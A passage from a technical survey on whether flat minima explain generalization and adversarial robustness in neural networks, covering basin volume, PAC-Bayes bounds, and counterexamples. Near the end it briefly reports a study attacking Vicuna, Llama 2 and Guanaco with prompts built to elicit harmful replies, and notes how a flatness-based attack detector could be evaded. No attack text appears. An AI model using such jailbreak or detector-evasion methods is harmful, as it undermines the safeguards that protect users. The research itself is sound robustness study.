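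The other main result concerns distributions that look the same in every direction but differ in how much of the data lies near the surface of the ball. The guarantee gets weaker as more of the data lies near the surface. When all the inputs lie on the surface, a network can fit any labels exactly and still satisfy the stability limit. Every training input is then a corner, as in the construction by Wen and colleagues.

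Liang, Cloninger and colleagues argue that this explains why networks memorize random Gaussian inputs more easily than real images. In high dimensions, Gaussian inputs all have nearly the same length, so they lie close to a sphere, while real images share patterns that many neurons respond to. This explanation is plausible, but the theorem doesn't give a rate for real images because they don't lie on a few flat balls.

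### Other losses, deeper networks and inputs outside the data

Nacson and colleagues note that their argument extends to other losses, but the limit it places on the function can then be very weak. With logistic loss, each example's contribution to the main part of the Hessian is multiplied by $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the predicted probability of the correct class. If a classifier gives every training example a score of 10 in favour of the correct class, this factor is about 0.000045, and the limit on the weighted slope changes rises from about $1/\eta$ to about $22{,}000/\eta$.

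All the theorems on creases apply to networks with a single hidden layer. The pyramid shows that they can't hold unchanged for deeper networks, since a network with two hidden layers can compute a function with an infinite weighted sum at a stable minimum. Ma and Ying's inequality applies to deep networks, but it needs the first-layer factor.

Nacson and colleagues summarize a result by Nar and Sastry (2018) that uses the step size to bound a network's output at the training inputs. It covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases, and implies that their outputs should be smaller at training inputs of larger magnitude. The bound doesn't limit how fast the function changes around those inputs.

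None of these limits constrains the function outside the convex hull of the training data. A hyperplane separates any input outside the hull from all the training data, and a neuron that is active only beyond that hyperplane can be arbitrarily steep, as in Vardhan and colleagues' networks. If a training image is a corner of the hull, as most images probably are when each has thousands of pixels, even an arbitrarily small change in some directions moves it outside the hull.

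## Basin volume and accuracy on new data

Large steps rule out sharp minima, but in high dimensions they still allow functions that fit noise exactly. The *volume hypothesis* is another account of which functions training finds, and it doesn't depend on the step size. Flat minima take up more of weight space than sharp ones, so almost any search for an exact fit is more likely to end in a flat one. If flat minima also tend to be accurate on new data, the hypothesis would explain why large networks generalize even though they could fit random labels.

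### The volume of a quadratic basin

The *basin volume* of a minimum is the volume of the region around it in which the loss stays below a chosen level $\varepsilon$. Near an exact fit with Hessian $H$, this region consists of the shifts $u$ with $\tfrac12u^\top Hu\le\varepsilon$. If all $p$ eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ are positive, it is an ellipsoid with half-axes $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\lambda_i}$, and its volume is

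$$V(\varepsilon)=\omega_p\,\frac{(2\varepsilon)^{p/2}}{\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2\cdots\lambda_p}},$$

where $\omega_p$ is the volume of the unit ball in $p$ dimensions.

Doubling the curvature in one direction shortens one half-axis of the basin by a factor of $\sqrt2$. Doubling it in 1,000 directions divides the basin's volume by $2^{500}$, or about $3\times10^{150}$, although the largest eigenvalue at most doubles. Weights picked at random from a region containing both basins would land in the flatter one about $10^{150}$ times as often as in the sharper one.

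Basin volume depends on the product of the eigenvalues, so it can rank minima differently from the other measures of sharpness. A minimum with eigenvalues 100 and 0.01 has the same volume as one with eigenvalues 1 and 1, but its largest eigenvalue is 100 times as large.

### Directions without curvature

At an exact fit to $n$ examples, the Hessian has at most $n$ nonzero eigenvalues. If the network has more than $n$ weights, the product of the eigenvalues is zero and the formula gives every exact fit an infinite volume. The curvature along a direction is zero whether the loss stays at zero, as on the floor of a valley, or rises more slowly than a quadratic, for example as $w^4$, so the Hessian can't be used to tell these cases apart.

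The *local learning coefficient* can. It comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models with such minima. Restrict the volume to a small neighbourhood of the minimum, so that it is finite, and let $\varepsilon$ shrink. The volume then behaves like

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx C\,\varepsilon^{\Lambda}\,(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{m-1},$$

where $C$ is a constant, $\Lambda$ is the local learning coefficient and $m$ is a whole number, usually 1. Halving the tolerated loss divides the volume by about $2^\Lambda$. A low coefficient means that the basin stays roomy as the tolerance tightens.

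| Loss near the minimum at zero | Hessian eigenvalues | Volume, up to a constant | Coefficient $\Lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | 2 and 2 | $\varepsilon$ | 1 |
| $100\,(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ | 200 and 200 | $\varepsilon$ | 1 |
| $w_1^2$ | 2 and 0 | $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 |
| $w_1^2+w_2^4$ | 2 and 0 | $\varepsilon^{3/4}$ | 3/4 |
| $w_1^2w_2^2$ | 0 and 0 | $\varepsilon^{1/2}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | 1/2 |

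The first two rows have the same coefficient even though one minimum is a hundred times sharper, because curvature affects only the constant $C$. The coefficient measures how many directions constrain the fit and how strongly the loss depends on them as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Rescaling multiplies all the volumes near a minimum by the same number, so it doesn't change the coefficient either.

In Bayesian statistics, $\Lambda$ determines how much probability a region of weight space keeps as data accumulate. If two regions fit the data equally well, each one's probability after $n$ examples is proportional to $n^{-\Lambda}$. If $\Lambda$ is 100 for the first region and 110 for the second, the first is $10^{30}$ times more probable after 1,000 examples. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses this theory to argue that generalization is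 "not just a question of broad basins".

The theory describes a network of fixed size and a growing dataset, so it is less useful for comparing exact fits when the dataset has fewer examples than the network has weights. If the weight gradients at the $n$ examples are linearly independent, the exact fits nearby form a smooth surface with $n$ curved directions away from it, and every fit on the surface has $\Lambda=n/2$. The constant $C$ then determines which of these fits a random search is more likely to find. The volume around a small patch of the surface is proportional to the patch's area divided by the square root of the product of the $n$ nonzero eigenvalues, so for patches of equal area, the volume is larger where this product is smaller.

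### Measuring good and bad minima

Testing the volume hypothesis requires networks that fit the training data exactly but perform badly on new data. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, produced such networks by "poisoning" the training loss with a second term that is low only when the network gives wrong answers on an extra set of examples. A large enough network can make both terms low, so it fits the real training data and performs badly elsewhere.

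The experiment used SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers that comes with 531,000 extra images. Networks with the same architecture and starting weights reached 100% training accuracy under both ordinary and poisoned training, but test accuracy was 97.1% after ordinary training and 28.2% after poisoned training.

Huang and colleagues estimated the volume of each basin by moving away from the minimum in 3,000 random directions and recording the distance $r$ at which the loss passed 0.1. The volume of the region within these distances is $\omega_p$ times the average of $r^p$ over all directions, where $p$ is the number of parameters and $\omega_p$ is the volume of the unit ball in $p$ dimensions. The estimated volumes were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger for the good minima than for the bad ones.

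A small difference in width is enough to produce this ratio. The network that Huang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had 269,722 weights. If the SVHN network was about that size, a basin 9% wider in every direction would have $10^{10{,}000}$ times the volume. A small bias in the measured distances could therefore change the volume ratio by thousands of orders of magnitude.

The average of $r^p$ is also hard to estimate. With 269,722 weights, a direction in which the basin extends 1% further contributes about $10^{1{,}165}$ times as much to the average. The result therefore depends on whichever of the 3,000 sampled directions extends furthest, and the basin may extend much further in directions too rare to appear in the sample. Fan and colleagues point out this problem and note that the method also misses parts of the basin that a straight line from the minimum can't reach without leaving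 the basin.

Rescaling also changes the volume when the rescaled layers have different numbers of weights. Multiplying a layer of $k_1$ weights by $\alpha$ and dividing the next layer's $k_2$ weights by $\alpha$ multiplies the volume by $\alpha^{k_1-k_2}$. With layers of 1,000 and 100 weights, doubling the first and halving the second multiplies the volume by $2^{900}$. Fan and colleagues show that rescaling leaves the volume unchanged in a model with two weights, where each layer has one weight and the factor is 1, but they leave open whether this holds more generally. They reduce the problem in their own measurements by scaling each random direction to the size of the weights in each layer or filter.

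Huang and colleagues also plotted the functions for two classes of points arranged in interlocking spirals. The network from ordinary training separated the spirals with a boundary far from the training points. In the poisoned network, most training points sat on small islands or narrow peninsulas of the correct class, so moving an input slightly would change the prediction. The sharp minimum was sensitive to input changes, but poisoning may have caused both the sharpness and the sensitivity. A network that must give wrong answers between its training points needs class boundaries close to those points.

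A preference for wide basins can also produce the wrong function. In another experiment, the correct boundary was a circle between two rings of points. When Huang and colleagues narrowed the gap between the rings, any circle separating them had to pass close to all the points. SGD instead found irregular boundaries that enclosed individual points of one class and stayed away from the other class, which had more points.

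### Finding fits without gradients

If basin volume explains generalization, networks trained without gradients should generalize too. Huang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 13 methods, two of which don't follow the gradient. All 13 gave far higher test accuracy than a linear model on products of pixel pairs, which reached 49% with about as many weights as their main CIFAR-10 network.

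Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, went further and used several methods that don't use gradients. The simplest, *guess-and-check*, draws all the weights uniformly at random and repeats until the network classifies every training example correctly. In experiments with very few training examples, these methods reached test accuracy comparable to that of SGD.

Guess-and-check is feasible only on tiny datasets. If random networks guessed independently between two classes for each example, about one in a million would classify 20 training examples correctly, and about one in $10^{15}$ would classify 50 correctly. The result therefore doesn't show that volume alone would produce accurate networks from 50,000 images.

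Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, give a theorem that covers larger datasets. It concerns a ReLU network of width $W$ and depth $D$ whose weights are drawn uniformly from all settings within fixed limits that fit $n$ examples to a given precision. They assume that a smaller network, of width $w$ and depth $d$, computes the true function. The large network can contain the smaller one if the remaining neurons don't interfere with it, which constrains about $wWD$ of the roughly $W^2D$ weights.

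Suppose each constrained weight has to lie within a fraction $1/q$ of its range. These good fits then fill a share of about $q^{-wWD}$ of weight space. A network that is wrong on a share $t$ of new inputs fits $n$ random examples with probability at most $(1-t)^n\le e^{-tn}$. Bad fits therefore take up less space than good ones once $tn$ exceeds $wWD\log q$, so the error of a random exact fit is at most about

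$$\frac{wWD\,\log q}{n}.$$

In general, $\log q$ grows in proportion to $d$. With $w=10$, $W=1{,}000$ and $D=10$, the bound requires about a hundredth as many examples as a bound that counts every weight, but it still requires at least several hundred thousand.

The bound gets worse as width grows, and for some models random search (guess-and-check) also generalizes worse. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves this for matrix factorization, in which a product of matrices stands in for a neural network. As the matrices get wider, guess-and-check eventually generalizes worse than gradient descent, though it improves as the number of matrices grows.

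Madhow and Wang also allow for wrong labels. If a share $\epsilon$ of the labels is wrong, their error bound is of order $W\epsilon$, up to logarithmic factors, where $W$ is the network's width. For a width of 1,000, $W\epsilon$ is 1 when one label in a thousand is wrong. In the proof, a small network computes the true function and adds a narrow spike at each mislabelled input. Such a network would be accurate on new data but sensitive to small input changes at the spikes. They don't claim that a random exact fit has these spikes, but their theorem doesn't rule them out.

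### Comparing SGD with random sampling

Sampling weights directly fails on larger datasets, but researchers can approximate its results. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) asked how often SGD finds each function, and how often random weights that fit the training data produce the same function. They estimated the second probability with Gaussian processes, which describe the outputs of infinitely wide random networks.

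In this comparison, a function's probability is the chance that the starting weights compute it. Rescaling a particular solution therefore does not change this probability, but it also does not depend on how sharp that solution is.

In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers learned to distinguish even from odd digits in 10,000 MNIST images. Mingard and colleagues identified each function by the labels it gave 100 test images, which allows $2^{100}$, or about $1.3\times10^{30}$, different functions. They trained the network a million times with squared error and drew a million samples from the Gaussian process.

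The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the random samples. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods, and each function's two probabilities usually differed by less than a factor of ten. About half of all possible functions get between 47 and 53 test images wrong, and only about one in $10^{25}$ gets three or fewer wrong. Random weights were therefore far more likely to produce an accurate function than a uniform choice among functions would be, even without SGD. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement between SGD and random sampling for convolutional networks on clothing images and for a network that classified film reviews.

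The comparison is coarse because two functions count as the same if they agree on 100 images, even if one is much steeper between those images. Most runs also stopped as soon as the network classified every training image correctly. The squared error can still be well above zero at that point, so these networks do not necessarily interpolate the training data.

Mingard and colleagues also measured sensitivity to inputs. For each function, they calculated the share of test images for which a small box around the image contained an input that the function classified differently. This share was lower for functions with higher probability. The result suggests that functions with large volumes are less sensitive to small input changes, but they constructed most of the low-probability functions in this test by flipping the answers on randomly chosen images. A network that misclassifies isolated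 images among similar ones will naturally have class boundaries close to them.

In theory, too, SGD and random sampling should differ. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would approximate Bayesian sampling if its gradient noise were constant and equally strong in all directions. It would then visit minima in proportion to their *evidence*, a Bayesian measure that is larger for wider minima. But when a network trained with squared error fits its data exactly, the gradient is zero on every batch, so the noise disappears.

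### More data and smaller basins

The poisoned networks of Huang and colleagues fitted more examples than the ordinary networks did. Each extra example can make the loss rise in more directions, so the difference in volume might come from the number of examples and have little to do with wrong answers. Fan and colleagues added correctly labelled data, which provides a useful control.

Networks were trained on different amounts of data, and their basins were all measured using the loss on the same small training sample, along 500 random directions per network. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the network trained only on the small sample had the largest basin and the lowest test accuracy. On MNIST, training on 60 images gave a test accuracy of 67.5%, while training on all 60,000 gave 97.7%. The network trained on all 60,000 images also fitted the 60 images, but at a sharper minimum.

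Training on the small sample found the largest basin and missed the smaller, more accurate ones. This supports the volume hypothesis and contradicts the idea that flatter minima generalize better. Adding poisoned images shrank the basin more than adding the same number of correctly labeled ones, so the wrong labels had an effect of their own.

The basin that training finds also gets smaller as the dataset grows. In the main MNIST network, the longest distance from the minimum to the edge of the basin fell roughly as $n^{-0.18}$. A thousand times more data makes this distance about 3.6 times shorter. Because the network has about 235,000 weights, that corresponds to a volume about 130,000 orders of magnitude smaller. The exponent depends on how the basin is measured. It was $-0.26$ with a loss limit of 0.01 instead of 0.1, and $-0.09$ without scaling the random directions.

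In two other tasks, a spiral classification problem and arithmetic modulo 97, networks trained on large samples sometimes ended up in smaller basins than networks trained on even more data. The differences were no larger than those between random seeds. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be many small basins with similar accuracy, which together take up more space than the few large ones. This is possible, but without a count of the basins, the volume hypothesis is consistent with either outcome, so these cases don't test it.

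The arithmetic task also showed *grokking*, in which test accuracy rises long after the network has fitted its training data. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss barely changed, test accuracy rose sharply and the basin shrank steadily. The network first reached a large-basin solution that memorized the examples, then moved to a sharper one that generalized.

### A bound from noise in the weights

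Flatness can still guarantee accuracy in combination with other quantities. The main theorem of this kind is the *PAC-Bayes bound*, which concerns a network whose weights $W$ receive random noise $u$ after training. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* gives a version for independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every weight. For a loss between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $n$ training examples:

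$$\mathbb E_u\,L_{\text{new}}(W+u)\;\le\;L(W)+\underbrace{\mathbb E_u\,L(W+u)-L(W)}_{\text{expected sharpness}}+4\sqrt{\frac1n\left(\frac{\|W\|^2}{2\sigma^2}+\ln\frac{2n}\delta\right)} .$$

Here $L$ is the training loss and $L_{\text{new}}$ is the expected loss on new data. The expected sharpness measures how much the noise raises the training loss. The last term penalizes weights that are large compared with the noise. It comes from the distance between the noisy weights and a *prior*, a distribution over the weights, here centred on zero, that is chosen before seeing the data.

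More noise reduces the penalty but increases the expected sharpness, which for small $\sigma$ is about $\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$. Ignoring the logarithm, the best choice of $\sigma$ at an exact fit gives a bound of about

$$3\left(\frac{\|W\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

A low trace therefore helps only if the weights are also small. Ma and Ying's inequality for input sensitivity also combines trace and weight size, but it uses only the first layer's weights.

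The bound is usually loose. With $\|W\|^2=800$, a trace of 20 and 60,000 examples, it is about 1.9, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1. Getting it below 0.1 would take about 430 million examples. Centring the prior on the random starting weights, which is allowed because they don't depend on the data, gives a tighter bound. $\|W\|$ then becomes the distance the weights moved during training, and if the squared distance is 20, the bound drops to about 0.56. The bound still applies only to the noisy network, averaged over the noise, and doesn't limit how fast the function changes with its input.

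*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* also tested whether these quantities rank trained networks correctly. Sharpness alone, measured as Keskar and colleagues did, ranked smaller networks incorrectly, since those trained on random labels were less sharp than those trained on true labels. In another test, the networks fitted 10,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images together with a growing number of randomly labelled ones. Test error rose with the number of random labels. Sharpness tracked this rise poorly, but at a given expected sharpness, the networks with higher test error had larger weights.

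In networks with one hidden layer trained on MNIST, the combination and test error both improved as the layer grew to 128 neurons. Beyond that size, the combination no longer explained why wider networks were more accurate.

### Flatness as a predictor of accuracy

Whether flatter minima are more accurate on new data depends on how the networks being compared differ. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) varied many training settings across more than 10,000 networks. It reported Kendall rank correlations of about 0.4 for measures that combine sharpness and weight size. A correlation of 0.4 means that a measure puts about 70% of pairs of networks in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

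| What differs between the networks | Which exact fits are more accurate | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | the flatter ones | Keskar and colleagues; Fan and colleagues |
| Number of examples with wrong labels | the flatter ones | Huang and colleagues |
| Many settings at once | usually the flatter ones | Jiang and colleagues |
| Settings of 56 vision transformers | no clear difference, or the sharper ones | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
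| Number of examples with correct labels | the sharper ones | Fan and colleagues |
| Length of training, in the arithmetic task | the sharper ones | Fan and colleagues |

Wrong labels and additional correct labels both make a minimum sharper, but wrong labels lower accuracy on new data and additional correct ones raise it. A sharp minimum may be one that satisfies many constraints, whether or not those constraints improve accuracy. This would also explain why flatness predicts accuracy best when the training data stay the same.

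Correlations between flatness and accuracy can't establish whether flatness itself improves accuracy, but a counterexample can show that flatness isn't enough to ensure high accuracy on new data. Wen and colleagues describe two networks that both have the lowest possible Hessian trace, a measure of sharpness. One is correct on every input, while the other is wrong on every new input.

The PAC-Bayes bound can distinguish these networks. The correct network needs four neurons, one for each combination of the two $\pm1$ coordinates that determine the label, so $\|W\|^2$ stays constant and the bound shrinks as $n$ grows. The memorizing network needs a neuron for every example, so its $\|W\|^2$ grows in proportion to $n$ and the bound does not improve.

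Wen and colleagues' example depends on first-layer biases. A bias has the same effect as an extra input that always equals 1, so adding such an input to the data can also determine whether all the flattest fits generalize.

Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, give a counterexample that doesn't need a neural network. The loss is convex, so every minimum is a global one. Each example $z$ is a list of $2^n$ random zeros and ones, where $n$ is the number of training examples. The weights have one coordinate for each entry of $z$ and an additional coordinate $w_0$, and the loss on one example is

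$$f(w,z)=\tfrac12\max\Big(0,\ \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_iz_iw_i^2+w_0^2}-\rho\Big)^2 .$$

The constant $\rho$ is the radius of a region around zero in which the loss is zero for every example. A given entry is zero in all $n$ training examples with probability $2^{-n}$. There are $2^n$ entries, so the probability that at least one is zero in every training example is about 63%.

If the weight for such an entry is 1 and all the others are 0, the training loss is zero. It stays zero for any change to the weights of length up to $\rho$, so this minimum is perfectly flat. But the entry equals 1 in half of all new examples, so the expected loss on new data is $\tfrac14(1-\rho)^2$. If instead $w_0=\rho$ and all the other weights are 0, the loss is zero on every possible example, so this minimum generalizes perfectly. But it is sharp, because increasing $w_0$ by any amount $s$ raises the loss to $\tfrac12s^2$.

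The sharp minimum lies on the edge of the flat region around zero, and the centre of that region is flat and perfectly accurate. The example therefore shows only that a flat minimum can be bad. Schliserman and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether methods that search for flat minima would avoid the bad ones.

Methods that search for flat minima can also provably generalize poorly. One such method takes gradient steps on the highest loss within a distance $r$ of the current weights. On a constructed problem, it converges to a flat minimum whose expected loss on new data stays above a fixed constant, provided that $r$ exceeds $\rho$ by about $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of steps. Ordinary gradient descent reaches an expected loss of order $1/n$ on convex problems of this kind. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), the version people use in practice, needs less computation but can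 also generalize poorly, and can end at a sharp minimum when a flat one exists. These are worst cases with particular step sizes and search distances, and they don't show that the methods usually do worse.

The constructions also need a number of weights that grows exponentially with the number of examples, which makes them compatible with the PAC-Bayes bound. In $2^n$ dimensions, random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ has a length of about $\sigma\,2^{n/2}$. The noise stays within the flat region only if $\sigma$ is at most about $\rho\,2^{-n/2}$, which makes $\|W\|^2/2\sigma^2$ at least about $2^{n-1}/\rho^2$. With 20 examples and $\rho=\tfrac12$, this lower bound is about two million.

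## Whether a flat minimum guarantees adversarial robustness

Accuracy on new data depends on how a network handles typical inputs, while adversarial robustness depends on how it handles the worst input an attacker can find near each of them. A network whose input gradients are small on average can still fail on such an input.

### From average gradients to the worst nearby input

Ma and Ying's inequality bounds the squared input gradient averaged over the training examples, but an attacker can choose the examples where the gradient is largest and perturb each one in the direction that does the most damage.

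A network can be steady under random noise and still be easy to attack, because the effect of a small change to an image depends heavily on the change's direction. Suppose a network's score for a CIFAR-10 image has an input gradient of length 1, spread evenly over the image's 3,072 numbers. Robustness tests commonly let an attacker change each number by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. If changes of that size have random signs, their effects mostly cancel, and the score moves by about 0.03. If each change has the same sign as the corresponding entry of the gradient, the effects add up, and the score moves by $\sqrt{3072}\cdot 8/255\approx1.7$.

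An attack also moves the image a finite distance, so a guarantee needs a bound on both the gradient at the image and how much the gradient can change within that distance.

In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (2025), published at ICLR 2026, Walter, Adilova and colleagues try to derive such a guarantee from relative flatness. They call a network robust at an example, for a radius $\delta$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$, if no input within $\delta$ of the example raises the loss by more than $\epsilon$. The prediction also stays correct if the loss stays below $\log 2\approx0.69$, because the correct class then has a probability above one half. They conclude that flatness implies local but not global robustness.

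### A formula for the last layer

Let $h$ be the $m$ features that the earlier layers compute from the input $x$. The last layer has a weight matrix $W$ with one row for each of the $k$ classes, and the predicted probabilities are $\hat y=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh)$. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the class scores is $\hat y-y$, where $y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Differentiating again removes the label $y$, and for one example the trace of the last layer's Hessian is

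$$\mathrm{tr}(H)=\|h\|^2\sum_{j=1}^k\hat y_j(1-\hat y_j).$$

Walter and colleagues multiply this by $\|W\|^2$, the sum of the squared weights in the layer:

$$B=\|W\|^2\,\|h\|^2\sum_{j=1}^k\hat y_j(1-\hat y_j).$$

$B$ is an upper bound on the relative flatness that Petzka and colleagues defined, and a large $B$ means a sharp minimum. Calculating $B$ takes little computation because it depends only on the features, the probabilities and the size of the weights.

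The sum in the formula shrinks as the network becomes more confident. The formula no longer contains the label, so if the features have the same length, a network that is 99% sure of the wrong class has the same curvature as one that is 99% sure of the right class.

Walter and colleagues use only the last layer because, in a ReLU network, all the curvature within each layer comes from the loss and passes backwards through the weights. If the last layer's Hessian is zero, so is the Hessian of every earlier layer. But large weights can amplify the curvature on the way back, so their claim that sharpness is highest in the last layer doesn't follow. In their own measurements on a WideResNet, $B$ was more than ten times higher four layers before the last.

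### From flatness to a robustness radius

The argument turns a change of the input into a change of the weights, much as Ma and Ying did at the first layer. Suppose the feature extractor has Lipschitz constant $K$ and its output $h$ has length at least $r$. An attack that moves the input by $\delta$ then moves the features by at most $K\delta$. The new features equal $h+\Delta Ah$ for some rotation or reflection $A$ and some $\Delta\le K\delta/r$. By the identity behind relative flatness, the attack has the same effect as a change of relative size $\Delta$ to the last layer's weights.

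Expanding the loss $\ell$ in powers of $\Delta$ gives

$$\text{rise in loss}\;\le\;\Delta\,\|W\|\,\|\nabla_W\ell\|+\frac{\Delta^2}{2}B+\text{remainder}.$$

Walter and colleagues then assume that the network is at a minimum and drop the gradient term. With their estimate of the remainder, and inputs of length at most 1, the bound becomes

$$\text{rise in loss}\;\le\;\frac{\delta^2K^2}{2r^2}B+\frac{\delta^3kmK^6}{24r^3}.$$

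Setting the right-hand side equal to $\epsilon$ and solving for $\delta$ should give a radius within which the loss can't rise by more than $\epsilon$. A smaller $B$ gives a larger radius, up to a limit set by the last term. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024) derived the same bound in *The Uncanny Valley*, an earlier version of the work, and stressed that flatness helps only if the feature extractor also has a low Lipschitz constant.

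### Flattening a network without moving its boundaries

To test the theory, Walter and colleagues trained four kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then multiplied the last layer's weights by a factor $s$ between 0.25 and 50. A larger $s$ makes the network more confident and its loss flatter, but doesn't change which class it predicts for any image.

The attacks were generated on the original network with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves an image a small step in a direction that raises the loss while keeping it within a fixed distance of its starting point. Under a weak attack of 25 steps of length 0.001, the original ResNet-18 still classified 90.33% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Along these attack paths, the loss rose much less in the flattened networks. With $s=50$, it stayed almost constant at first and then rose sharply.

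Two-class logistic loss shows the same behaviour. Suppose that, before scaling, an attack lowers the score difference in favour of the correct class from 2 to $-1$.

| Score difference before scaling | Loss, $s=0.25$ | Loss, $s=1$ | Loss, $s=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.474 | 0.127 | 0.000000002 |
| 1 | 0.576 | 0.313 | 0.00005 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| $-1$ | 0.826 | 1.313 | 10.0 |

The class changes at a score difference of 0 in every column. The flattest network has the smallest rise in loss before that point and the largest beyond it. The experiment therefore confirms that scaling flattens the loss around correctly classified images, but an attacker still has to alter an image just as much to change the prediction.

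With the common limit of 8/255 per pixel value, projected gradient descent reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18 to 0%. With the last layer multiplied by 100, accuracy under the same attack was 93%, as high as on unaltered images. But adversarial examples made for the original network fooled the scaled networks every time, as they had to, because scaling doesn't change any prediction. The attack on the scaled network failed to find such examples, probably because of rounding. Scaling turns a score difference of 2 into 200, and the gradient then contains a factor of about $10^{-87}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero.

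Walter and colleagues also found that the loss stayed low for longer during the attack on images that started with a lower $B$. The correlation was strong on CIFAR-10 and weaker on CIFAR-100. Prediction confidence probably explains much of this correlation, because an image far from the class boundary tends to have a confident prediction and therefore a low $B$.

Walter and colleagues trained a network on attacked images, and it kept its loss low over distances about 20 times as long as an ordinary network did. This more robust network was slightly sharper, with a Hessian trace of about 1.0 compared with 0.6 for the ordinary network. They attribute the greater sharpness to the network's lower confidence.

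### Wrong answers in flat regions

With the stronger attack, $B$ rose for the first few steps and then fell almost to zero, while the loss on the correct label kept rising until it levelled off. Walter and colleagues call the flat region where the attacked images end up the *uncanny valley*. The pattern appeared in all four network types on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the unaltered images already lay in fairly sharp regions, but the attacks again ended in flat ones.

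The formula for $B$ explains the rise and fall. At first the network is confident in the correct class. As the attack approaches the boundary, the probabilities even out and the curvature peaks. Past the boundary, the network becomes confident in a wrong class and the curvature falls again. With two classes, as the correct class's probability drops from 0.99 to 0.5 and then to 0.01, the sum in the formula goes from 0.02 to 0.5 and back to 0.02.

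"Valley" is a slightly misleading name, because the loss surface there is steep and only its curvature is close to zero. Walter and colleagues write that the gradients nearly vanish as well, but this isn't true of the loss for the correct label. If the network is certain of a wrong class, the derivative $\hat y-y$ has one entry near 1 and another near $-1$, so its length is about 1.4.

Training on attacked images moved the flat regions further away. In the 2024 experiments, an attack of 12/255 left images in sharp regions when the network had been trained against changes of more than 5/255, but an attack of 24/255 with 50 steps reached flat regions in these networks too. The results for language models were less consistent. Walter and colleagues attacked Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco with text designed to elicit harmful replies. On average, the prompts for Vicuna moved into sharper and then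 slowly into flatter regions, while those for Llama 2 stayed in comparatively sharp ones. Walter and colleagues suspect that stronger attacks would also reach flat regions in Llama 2, but they didn't test this.

Because $B$ changes during an attack, it might help detect one. A single threshold on $B$ separated unaltered from attacked CIFAR-10 images with 92% accuracy in a WideResNet. But the attack wasn't designed to avoid detection, and an attacker who knew about the threshold could aim for an image with an ordinary value of $B$.

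Walter and colleagues also conclude that robustness beyond a local neighbourhood requires the loss to curve sharply away from the data. The sharp ridge at the class boundary is consistent with this, but every classifier that is confident on both sides of a boundary has such a ridge, however far the boundary is from the data.

### A minimum on average is not a minimum for each example

Opazo (2026) showed in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* that the robustness radius can be wrong. Training minimizes the average loss, so the average gradient is zero at a minimum, but the gradients of individual examples can be large if they cancel. An attacker changes one example at a time, and the loss on that example can rise in proportion to $\delta$, so a bound with only $\delta^2$ and $\delta^3$ terms is too low for small enough $\delta$.

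Opazo's counterexample has two classes and a single feature, which equals the input. All three training inputs are $x=1$, two with label 1 and one with label 0. If the weights are $w_0$ and $w_1$, the predictions depend only on $\beta=w_1-w_0$, and the average loss is

$$\tfrac23\log(1+e^{-\beta})+\tfrac13\log(1+e^{\beta}).$$

Its derivative is the predicted probability of class 1 minus $\tfrac23$, so the minimum is where this probability equals $\tfrac23$, at $\beta=\log2\approx0.693$. At the minimum, the loss on each example with label 1 has a gradient of $-\tfrac13$ with respect to $\beta$, and the loss on the example with label 0 has a gradient of $\tfrac23$. These nonzero gradients add up to zero.

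Now move one input with label 1 from 1 to 0.99. The loss on it rises from $\log(1+2^{-1})$ to $\log(1+2^{-0.99})$, which is an increase of $2.32\times10^{-3}$. For the published bound, take $w_0=0$ and $w_1=\log2$, so that $B=(\log2)^2\cdot\tfrac49\approx0.214$. With $K=1$, $r=0.99$, $k=2$ and $m=1$, the bound is

$$\frac{0.01^2}{2\cdot0.99^2}\cdot0.214+\frac{0.01^3\cdot2}{24\cdot0.99^3}\approx1.10\times10^{-5}.$$

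The actual increase is more than 210 times larger. Nearly all of it comes from the missing gradient term. The loss has a slope of 0.231 with respect to the feature, so this term contributes $0.231\times0.01=2.31\times10^{-3}$. For a tolerance of $\epsilon=10^{-4}$, the published expression gives a safe radius of 0.030, but the increase in loss exceeds the tolerance after a move of about 0.0004.

This network isn't an interpolating solution, since no function can give the same input two different labels. At an exact fit with squared error, every example's gradient is zero and the objection no longer applies. But Walter and colleagues use cross-entropy, where the gradient only approaches zero and the curvature shrinks along with it. If two classes have opposite weight rows, both parallel to the features, the gradient term for a confident, correct prediction is about $2/(\Delta f)$ times the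 curvature term, where $f$ is the score difference. With $f=10$, the correct class has a probability of 0.99995, and at $\Delta=0.01$ the gradient term is still 20 times larger. Both terms are tiny here, but the curvature term alone is not a valid bound.

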